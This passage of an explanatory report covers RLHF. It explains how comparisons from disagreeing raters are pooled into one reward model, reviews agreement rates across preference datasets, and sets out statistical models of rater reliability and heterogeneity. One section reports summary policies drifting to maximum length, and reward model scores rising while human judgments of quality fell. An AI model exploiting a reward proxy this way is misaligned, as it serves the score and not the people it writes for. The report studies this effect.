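# Training one AI model on the feedback of people who disagree: what the pooled signal rewards and whether training still converges

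## How do many people's judgements become one training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. The model first learns from a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and it writes by drawing from those probabilities. In RLHF, raters (also called annotators, labellers or users) then compare pairs of the model's outputs and pick the better of each pair. A second program learns to predict their picks, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that this program predicts raters will prefer. Developers ask for comparisons because picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

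In 2011, two groups independently proposed that a learning system could infer its objective from choices between behaviours instead of from a hand-written numerical reward, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI developed this idea into a method for training language models, with a project on summaries in 2020 and one on a general assistant in 2022.

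Human comparisons are now one of several inputs to training. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, written for OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe programs trained on millions of human preference judgements as the predominant mechanism in RLHF. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises that model's training as reinforcement learning of reasoning plus written policies, and doesn't mention comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among its crowd workers' jobs, but gives a written constitution as the source of the values that later training aims for.

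### One comparison of two summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is tomorrow, with a girl he met a few days ago. He had a girlfriend for three years, though they never properly dated. His own summary mentions that relationship and says he is terrified. An early model, which had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, left out both details and instead mentioned that he met the girl a few days ago.

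His own summary is A and the model's is B. Raters in the project judged which summary better conveyed a post to somebody who could not read it, and reasonable people could disagree about this pair. A shows how he feels but might suggest that he has just come out of a long relationship, while B is accurate and a bit flat. If a rater picks A, the resulting training example consists of the post, the two summaries and a marker for the winner.

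### From picks to scores

To turn picks into numbers, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It gives each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ (here, the Reddit post) a score $r(x,y)$, which the field calls its reward. The chance of a pick then depends only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

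Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, a rater picks A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance of picking A is 73%, a gap of 2 makes it 88%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. Some versions multiply the gap by a number $\beta$, the sharpness of raters' choices. When $\beta$ is large, raters almost always pick the option with the higher score, even if the gap is small. The training methods described below set $\beta$ to 1.

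Nobody observes the scores, so a reward model estimates them. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the summarising model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues describe in statistical terms, the network turns a prompt and an output into a list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of that list. Fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the winning output's list and the losing output's list.

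The fitting procedure looks for the reward function that makes the observed picks most probable. That is the same as minimising the pooled loss

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,w_i)-r(x_i,l_i)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $w_i$ is the output that won comparison $i$, and $l_i$ is the one that lost. If the reward model currently scores A one point above B, a pick of A adds 0.31 to the sum and a pick of B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network to bring the average down, so a surprising pick moves the scores more than an expected one.

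The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every summary of the beach post changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Stiennon and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

### Where the raters drop out

The summary project released 64,832 comparisons, and OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the company hired about 80 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a team of about 40 to extend the method to a general assistant. Their raters ranked four to nine outputs at a time. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, which went into the same kind of loss.

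That loss does not identify the raters. The index $i$ counts comparisons, and the reward depends only on a prompt and an output. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one ranking together during training, but only because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled such closely correlated pairs. The reward was still the same function for every rater, although the raters agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time.

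Suppose 100 raters each compare A and B once, and 73 pick A. For this pair, the loss is smallest when the reward gap between A and B is $\log(73/27)$, which is almost exactly 1. Two very different crowds could have produced this split. In the first, all 100 raters lean towards A by the same amount, and each would pick B 27% of the time. This variation in one person's answers to the same question is within-rater noise. In the second, 73 raters would always pick A and the other 27 would always pick B. These stable differences between people are heterogeneity. Minimizing the pooled loss gives the same reward gap for both crowds.

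Dropping the raters' names therefore assumes that one reward function lies behind every choice and that any disagreement is random in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explicitly states the shared reward function as an assumption. Pooling also makes raters interchangeable. A contractor who makes 5,000 comparisons counts fifty times as much in the sum as one who makes 100, and the formula does not depend on who saw which posts.

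Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence that this was tolerable for their own team. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the remaining group's picks with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters whose comparisons the models had trained on. The drop is small, but it doesn't show that the raters agreed, because predictions would carry over just as well if every group contained the same mixture of two camps. The raters had also passed a screening test and followed shared instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers.

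A comparison at OpenAI suggests that what a reward model rewards depends on whose feedback it learns from. Sodhi and colleagues compared reward models from two groups of raters, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and the other made up of experts who knew the company's policies better. The ordinary users' model gave higher scores to confident answers that accepted the user's premise, while the experts' model gave higher scores to direct answers that were careful about facts. The prompts and outputs also differed between the groups, so the raters may not explain the whole difference.

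### Training the model on the score

The language model is then trained to produce outputs that score highly. At this stage researchers call it a policy, $\pi$, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to output $y$ for a prompt $x$. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring summaries more probable. In the Reddit project OpenAI repeated this for a million summaries.

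With nothing to hold it back, the policy can drift towards kinds of text that the reward model has never seen and scores badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference policy to write a given summary, that summary loses $2.3\lambda$ points. The average penalty over everything the policy writes is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy near familiar text and to stop it from collapsing onto a single way of writing.

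The policy that maximises the penalised score on average has an exact formula:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Say the reference policy was equally likely to write A and B, and A scores one point higher. The trained policy then writes A $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as often as B. With $\lambda = 1$ that is 2.7 times as often, which is the raters' own 73–27 split. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it is about 22,000 times as often. How far a modest majority among raters turns into near-certainty in the model depends on a number that the developers choose.

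Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \lambda \log[\pi^{*}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)] + \lambda \log Z(x)$. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, because computing it means summing over every possible output. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two outputs for the same prompt, so the term cancels. That leaves a loss in the policy itself:

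$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(w_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w_i\mid x_i)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(l_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l_i\mid x_i)}\right)$$

When the policy starts equal to the reference policy, every gap is zero and every comparison contributes 0.69 to the loss. Each step then raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with the largest changes where the current ordering is most wrong. The two routes can still behave differently during training because, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), DPO enforces the penalty only at the solution. DPO sums over the same anonymous comparisons, so it also assumes a single reward.

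### Three senses of convergence

Whether this kind of training converges depends on which quantity has to settle. One possibility is the reward estimate. As raters supply more comparisons, the fitted scores may approach fixed values, apart from an arbitrary constant added to all the scores for a prompt. Whether they do depends on the data, assuming the fitting procedure can find the best fit to whatever comparisons are available.

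The optimiser searches for that fit by changing the network a little at each step, using either a fixed set of comparisons or a fixed reward model. It settles if further steps make less and less difference. It can settle on a poor estimate, for instance when there are too few comparisons.

Training can also continue across successive versions of a model. In both OpenAI projects, the process could be repeated, with the new policy writing new outputs, raters comparing them, and training starting again. In a simpler retraining loop, people choose one output from a pool (researchers call this curation), and the chosen outputs become training data for the next version. The retrained model settles if each version eventually comes out nearly the same as the one before.

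Training that converges in any of these senses may still settle on a bad policy. Raters in the Reddit project tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that its models "converged to the longest allowable length". After correcting for length, the larger model beat human-written summaries in 65% of comparisons, down from 70%. OpenAI also trained policies with weaker and weaker penalties, and past a certain point raters judged the summaries worse even as the reward model scored them higher. One such policy was given a 28-year-old's question about taking up gymnastics, and its summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

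Those failures can occur even when raters agree. OpenAI warns that when raters disagree, the method cannot determine what the desired behaviour should be, and suggests hiring raters from the groups the technology will affect. That changes whose choices enter the dataset, but the loss still pools them.

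## How much do raters disagree, and why?

Theoretical papers on pooled feedback often cite agreement rates from three early projects, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, as evidence that raters disagree. In those projects, two people who judged the same pair of outputs picked the same winner between 63% and 77% of the time. The figures date from 2020 to 2022 and compare different kinds of people. Most of the projects' training data came from a single rater per pair.

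### The figures from 2020 to 2022

In Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarization project at OpenAI, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. On pairs of summaries from one small model, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The researchers had trained the raters, kept those who agreed with them often enough, and fired the worst performers, so the 77% is partly a result of selection. They usually collected one label per pair, but drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool to check agreement.

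Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced the training data for the general assistant agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced none of the data and hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have produced the agreement. Most comparisons again had one rater because of cost.

The lowest agreement figure, about 63%, comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which measured how often Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on roughly 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues called this poor and suspected a bad sample, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set. They had largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Each crowdworker was also choosing between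 two replies in their own chat, while the researchers later judged replies from someone else's chat, so their position differed from that of a second rater in OpenAI's projects.

### What a percentage leaves out

Two people who pick at random between two options agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each person uses each answer. If chance agreement is 50%, then 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26. Chance agreement can be far higher. *PairPref* (2026) describes a quality check in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. The check contained almost nothing to disagree about, so chance agreement was also 99.5% and kappa was exactly zero.

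Agreement also depends on how close the two outputs are. In the Reddit project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Leaving out ties also raises agreement. *MindTailor* (2026) cites human agreement figures from Zheng and colleagues (2023) of about 63% with ties and 81% without. Stiennon and colleagues excluded any comparison where either person was indifferent, and Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences from their dataset.

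Even a corrected figure would be the same for the previous section's two crowds. In the first, every rater has a 73% chance of preferring summary A, and in the second, 73% of raters always prefer A and the rest never do. Two raters drawn at random from either crowd agree about 60% of the time. Telling the crowds apart requires asking the same people twice, because raters in the first would repeat their answer 61% of the time and raters in the second would always repeat it.

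If each pair is judged only once, none of this disagreement is visible, even in a dataset of 100,000 pairs, because no pair has a second label to compare with the first.

### Later data with several raters or rater identities

Newer datasets either send the same pair of responses to several people or keep an anonymous identifier for each rater. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, had four people judge each pair after taking a test on easy cases. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced PRISM, which covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe the largest dataset, Meta's Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The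 count of MultiPref's raters comes from *RE-PO* (2025), which used their identifiers to estimate each rater's reliability.

| Dataset | Raters | Raters per item | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 227 | 4 per pair | 39% of pairs divide raters; weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | several per pair | 3–5 per pair | 24% of pairs divide raters; weighted kappa 0.39 |
| HREF | 16 | 4 per pair | agreement of 59.5% to 74.3%, depending on the task |
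| PRISM | 1,500 | 1 per prompt | no direct agreement rate |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | measurable on those prompts |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair of outputs as divisive if raters picked different winners, unless every rater called it a tie or expressed only a slight preference. Near-ties can't explain all of these disagreements. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one output and others strongly preferred the other.

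The first public version of HelpSteer2 understated how much its raters disagreed. Its developers had removed the examples with high disagreement and, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), published only the mean scores.

PRISM has a different weakness, which is that almost no two raters judged the same item. Raters wrote their own prompts and scored answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people whose prompts asked "Does God exist?". Across such clusters, people's preferences still differed. The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who was rating. Mistral 7B rose seven places among African raters, and PaLM 2 fell four among Americans. Some of this variation is probably sampling noise, because the order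 of the top ten also changed between random groups of 100 people. In the US sample, the most popular model was a rater's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others.

All of these figures depend on which outputs people compare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using answers that the researchers had deliberately varied, for instance from secular to traditional. They then drew sets of four answers from language models in the usual way, and on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer. When they prompted the models to write four answers with diverse values, 60% of the sets did. Two people who differ over religion may well agree about which of two secular replies to a grieving user is better, and that agreement would overstate how much they have in common.

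### The same rater on another day

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, traces it to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random from systematic variation. The simplest kind of random variation occurs when a rater answers the same question differently when asked again.

In October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported a direct test of whether raters agree with themselves. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later they judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%), counting a switch to "about the same" as a change. They chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".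 The sample is tiny and the task unusual, but these people agreed with themselves no more often than OpenAI's raters agreed with each other.

In a larger study, *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. The researchers paired very similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, far above the 20% for all pairs combined, which implies that raters with many pairs were much more consistent than the rest.

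In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by likely cause. They judged that the rater had no real opinion to report in 25 cases, including one where a person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They attributed 14 to preferences that people make up on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Four looked like mistakes in the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. The 25 cases with no real opinion are 57% of these 44 cases, not of all PRISM ratings.

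The scores also overstate how much disagreement matters for training on comparisons. PRISM raters saw no numbers on the slider, and they scored each opening answer beside others. A greeting might score 50 next to three better greetings and 100 next to three bad ones. A rater who scores everything lower on a bad day still prefers the same answers.

PluriHarms compared 100 people's harm ratings on seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that three of the pairs had the same meaning in different words. On those, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request about the same kind of sabotage. On the other four pairs, one prompt should have rated as more harmful, but in 8% of the paired ratings it scored more than 15 points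 lower than the other.

The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were symmetric noise, removing it would not shift the average. But part of the gap may arise because raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

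### Tired or distressed raters

A rater's judgements might also shift for hours or weeks at a time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that raters under sustained strain start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Their evidence comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see a lot of violent material with little support, and they have no measurements from people who compare model outputs.

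Stiennon and colleagues included a rough check for drift in the Reddit project. Most batches contained comparisons between summaries from a fixed early model and human-written ones, and the raters' preference between the two stayed about the same throughout. This is some evidence against slow changes in the whole group, but the check would miss a rater who gets careless towards the end of each shift.

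### Unclear questions and acceptable answers

Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret an ambiguous prompt differently. One HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one output, the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other, it prints a command prompt and waits. Which is better depends on what the user meant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in 20% of the divisive MultiPref pairs they examined and 22% of those from HelpSteer2.

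The instructions can be ambiguous too. "Helpful" might mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each could answer consistently, so asking them twice would not reveal the ambiguity. *Safe RLHF* (2023) has evidence that unclear criteria contribute to disagreement. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. About a third of the verdicts still differed, so unclear criteria explain only part of the disagreement.

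Discussion had a much larger effect in the Reddit project, where researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had talked through with each other. Some had presumably missed something in the post at first or weighed the criteria differently. Some may also have deferred to a colleague.

In other cases both outputs are fine, and a forced choice between them creates the disagreement. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice in *Hidden Consensus*. They recruited 20 Malaysians and wrote prompts about topics from Malaysian online discussions. Three models answered every prompt, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not, with a short reason. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Another 21 prompts had one such answer, and one had none. Their example is the year of Malaysia's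 independence. People may accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that people found most of the answers acceptable, but not that different cultural perspectives lay behind their choices. To show that, Chua and colleagues have to rely on the written reasons.

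### Taste and values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that most disagreement in their data reflects individual preferences. Three of them read 50 divisive pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and labelled the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, the two outputs for a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting was labelled in 20% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and errors in the outputs in 14% and 24%.

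This is good evidence that the outputs differed in ways people can reasonably care about, but weaker evidence that the raters had stable tastes, because nobody asked them again. A rater who picked the short necklace answer might prefer brevity in general, or might have been in a hurry. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

The Meta survey gives better evidence of stable differences between people, because each person answered 20 prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues averaged each participant's choices on two scales, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations of extremes. Averages over so few choices would show some spread even if everyone had the same leanings. Still, the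 survey and PRISM's religious clusters suggest that some disagreement would remain even if every rater were perfectly attentive.

### What more labels would average away

If a developer collects ten times as many labels, independent slips matter less, because a rater who misreads response A today may misread response B tomorrow. The reward model then gets a better estimate of how often people pick A. Passing moods also average out, provided they are unrelated between raters and push equally in both directions.

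Moods that raters share do not average out. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, raters give a fifth of the labels under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick one kind of answer. This shifts the pooled rate for that kind of answer by 3 points, however many labels are collected. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation among RLHF raters, so the 48 is only an example.

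Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of how many raters read an ambiguous prompt each way, but removing the ambiguity requires rewriting the prompt or the instructions. When both outputs are acceptable, raters' choices may settle near 50–50, the same result as when two equally large groups strongly disagree. More labels also don't reduce differences in taste and values. They measure the share of raters with each preference more accurately, but only for the population the developer recruited from.

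Majority votes can make disagreement look like error. In the Reddit project, taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but this doesn't show that the outvoted rater was usually wrong. If people split 83 to 17 on every comparison, any two would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would match a fourth person 78% of the time, whether the 17% had made mistakes or held a firm minority view.

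Asking raters the same question twice would help to tell these apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest doing this with a small set of questions. In 2020, OpenAI's raters spent 10–20% of their time on shared questions. If some of those were repeated a few days later, researchers could measure disagreement both between raters and within them in the same amount of time.

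## How is disagreement between raters modelled?

Few preference datasets include the same person's answers to a repeated question, so researchers usually have to assume something about why raters disagree, and they build that assumption into the formula for a single vote. In the simplest formulas, everyone shares one reward and raters differ only in how reliably they vote for the better output, so disagreement is treated as error. In more flexible formulas, each rater or group has its own reward, so two people can vote differently without either being wrong.

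All of these formulas extend the Bradley-Terry model. Plain pooling models every rater as picking A with the same probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta = r(x,A)-r(x,B)$ is the reward gap.

### Raters who differ in reliability

The smallest change is to give each rater $j$ their own sharpness:

$$P_j(A \text{ over } B)=\sigma(\beta_j\Delta)$$

With a gap of 1, a rater with $\beta_j=3$ picks A 95% of the time, and one with $\beta_j=0.2$ picks it 55% of the time. As long as no $\beta_j$ is negative, everyone agrees about which output is better. Liu and colleagues describe $\beta_j$ as a measure of reliability or expertise, but a low value can also come from a rater who hardly cares about the difference between A and B, because that rater votes just like one who isn't paying attention. The same person may also be reliable on recipes but unreliable on tax law, so some versions let $\beta_j$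 vary with the topic.

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced, gives each rater a probability $\eta_j$ of agreeing with the true preference:

$$P_j(A \text{ over } B)=\eta_j\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

If $\eta_j=1$, the model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If $\eta_j=0.5$, the rater is a "spammer" who votes at random, and their votes don't affect the fit. If $\eta_j=0$, the rater is "malicious" or poorly informed, and each of their votes counts as a vote for the other output.

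The two formulas differ most when the choice is easy. When the gap is 1, a Crowd-BT rater with $\eta_j=0.9$ and a sharpness-model rater with $\beta_j=0.78$ both pick A 69% of the time. When the gap is 5, the Crowd-BT rater still picks B about 11% of the time, but the sharpness-model rater does so only 2% of the time. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who misclick or misread instructions, while the sharpness model suits raters who struggle with close calls.

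Crowd-BT was designed for tasks such as ranking texts by reading difficulty, where the idea of a true order makes sense. Even there, the majority can determine which answers count as true. When no expert answers are available, Chen and colleagues suggest using a pair as a test question if more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90% of them agree.

Two papers combine these ideas by letting sharpness go below zero. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each crowdworker a $\beta_j$ between −1 and 1, where −1 means an adversary who reliably prefers the worse item. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use the same formula to train simulated robots. During training, a rater's $\beta_j$ rises with each vote that agrees with the current reward and falls with each vote against it, so the algorithm ends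 up trusting, ignoring or reversing each rater's votes.

Votes alone cannot determine both the scores and the $\beta_j$ in this model, because the predicted votes depend only on the product $\beta_j\Delta$. Doubling every score and halving every $\beta_j$ changes no prediction, which is harmless, and Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by convention. Reversing the sign of every score and every $\beta_j$ also changes no prediction. This is more serious, because seven reliable raters and three perverse ones then fit the data exactly as well as three reliable raters and seven perverse ones. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two by assuming that most raters are reliable. In their simulations with a reliable majority, the algorithm found the right sign about 99% of the time.

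Shejole and colleagues also describe an older model, BARP, that adds a rater-specific bonus for items from a particular group:

$$P_j(A \text{ over } B)=\sigma\big(\Delta+\theta_j(g_A-g_B)\big)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if an item belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_j$ is the rater's bias. The word "bias" fits when the items are job applicants and the group is men, but when the items are chatbot answers and the group is answers with bullet points, $\theta_j$ looks more like taste.

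### Raters who use the scale differently

Some projects ask for scores instead of picks, and people use scales differently. One rater may give most answers between 60 and 80 while another uses everything from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after the reward model has been trained, by fitting a line for each rater:

$$\text{score}_j(x,y)=a_j\,r(x,y)+b_j+\text{noise}$$

The slope $a_j$ is how many points the rater adds per unit of reward, and $b_j$ is their baseline. Most raters have given too few scores to pin down a line of their own, so Raj pulls each estimate towards the population average:

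$$\hat a_j=\omega_j\,a_j^{\text{own}}+(1-\omega_j)\,\bar a,\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

In this formula, $\tau^2$ is the true variance of slopes between raters, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of the slope estimated from rater $j$'s scores alone. If the two are equal, the estimate is halfway between the rater's own slope and the average. With four times as many scores from that rater, $V_j$ falls to a quarter and the rater's own slope gets a weight of 0.8. Baselines are estimated the same way.

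On 1,394 PRISM raters, fitting each rater with a pull towards the average reduced the typical error in predicting a score from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100, a reduction of 8.6%. Fitting each rater separately, without that pull, gave an error of 23.7. Much of the gain comes from knowing which raters are generous and which are harsh, since part of it remained even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores.

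An error of 23 points is still large, and the correction does not address disagreement about which output is better. A straight line with a positive slope cannot change the order of two outputs. The reward model predicted 68.34% of pairwise preferences correctly both before and after the correction. When two outputs are compared, the baseline cancels and the slope becomes a sharpness parameter, so PEBS reduces to $\sigma(\beta_j\Delta)$ for training on pairwise choices.

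### Noise added to a shared utility

The Bradley-Terry formula can also come from a random utility model, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain. Every output has a shared utility, a random amount gets added to it, and the rater picks the output with the higher total:

$$U(y)=r(x,y)+\varepsilon_y$$

If each $\varepsilon_y$ is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, then A wins with probability exactly $\sigma(\Delta)$. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone model, which behaves very similarly. The Gumbel version extends easily to larger sets, where the chance that $y$ is a rater's favourite is $e^{r(x,y)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r(x,y')}$ over all options $y'$. To rank them all, the rater picks a favourite, then a favourite from those left, and so on.

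The formula does not specify when the noise is drawn. If it is drawn again for every vote, it is within-rater noise. If it is drawn once for each rater and output, it is a stable personal taste, and the rater never changes their answer. A's win rate is $\sigma(\Delta)$ in both cases, so fitting a Bradley-Terry model to win rates does not by itself require treating disagreement as error.

The independent draws impose a restriction, however. Suppose half of raters prefer a long answer and half a short one, and a near-copy of the short answer is added to the options. Under the model, each answer gets a third of the picks. But if raters really differ in taste, those who prefer the long answer will still pick it, and the two short answers will split the other half. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem.

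### Types of rater

A mixture model divides raters into types, each with its own reward function. With two types, where $q$ is the share of the first,

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=q\,\sigma(\Delta_1)+(1-q)\,\sigma(\Delta_2)$$

Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the reward gaps for the two types, which can have any size and either sign. Disagreement between types reflects a real difference in reward, while disagreement within a type is still noise.

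*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer one answer, by 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The first answer wins 56% of comparisons. A population in which nobody is offended and everyone prefers the first answer by 0.24 would produce the same win rate.

Some mixtures of raters can be detected in the pooled comparisons. Suppose a third of raters rank three outputs A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the closest Bradley-Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score.

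If the data record who cast each vote, a fitting algorithm can use each rater's votes to estimate how likely they are to belong to each type, refit each type's reward with those probabilities as weights, and repeat both steps. Some training methods then build a separate model for each type. Fang and colleagues call mixtures notoriously difficult to analyse. Real people also probably don't fall into a few discrete types.

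### A reward for every rater

At the flexible end, every rater has a reward for every output. Put these in a table $\Theta$ with a row for each rater and a column for each output, and the chance that rater $j$ picks A is $\sigma(\Theta_{jA}-\Theta_{jB})$. Without further assumptions, one person's votes say nothing about anyone else's, and the table has far too many entries to estimate. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) makes it manageable by assuming that tastes depend on only a few factors, such as quality, price and looks:

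$$\Theta_{jy}=v_j\cdot w_y$$

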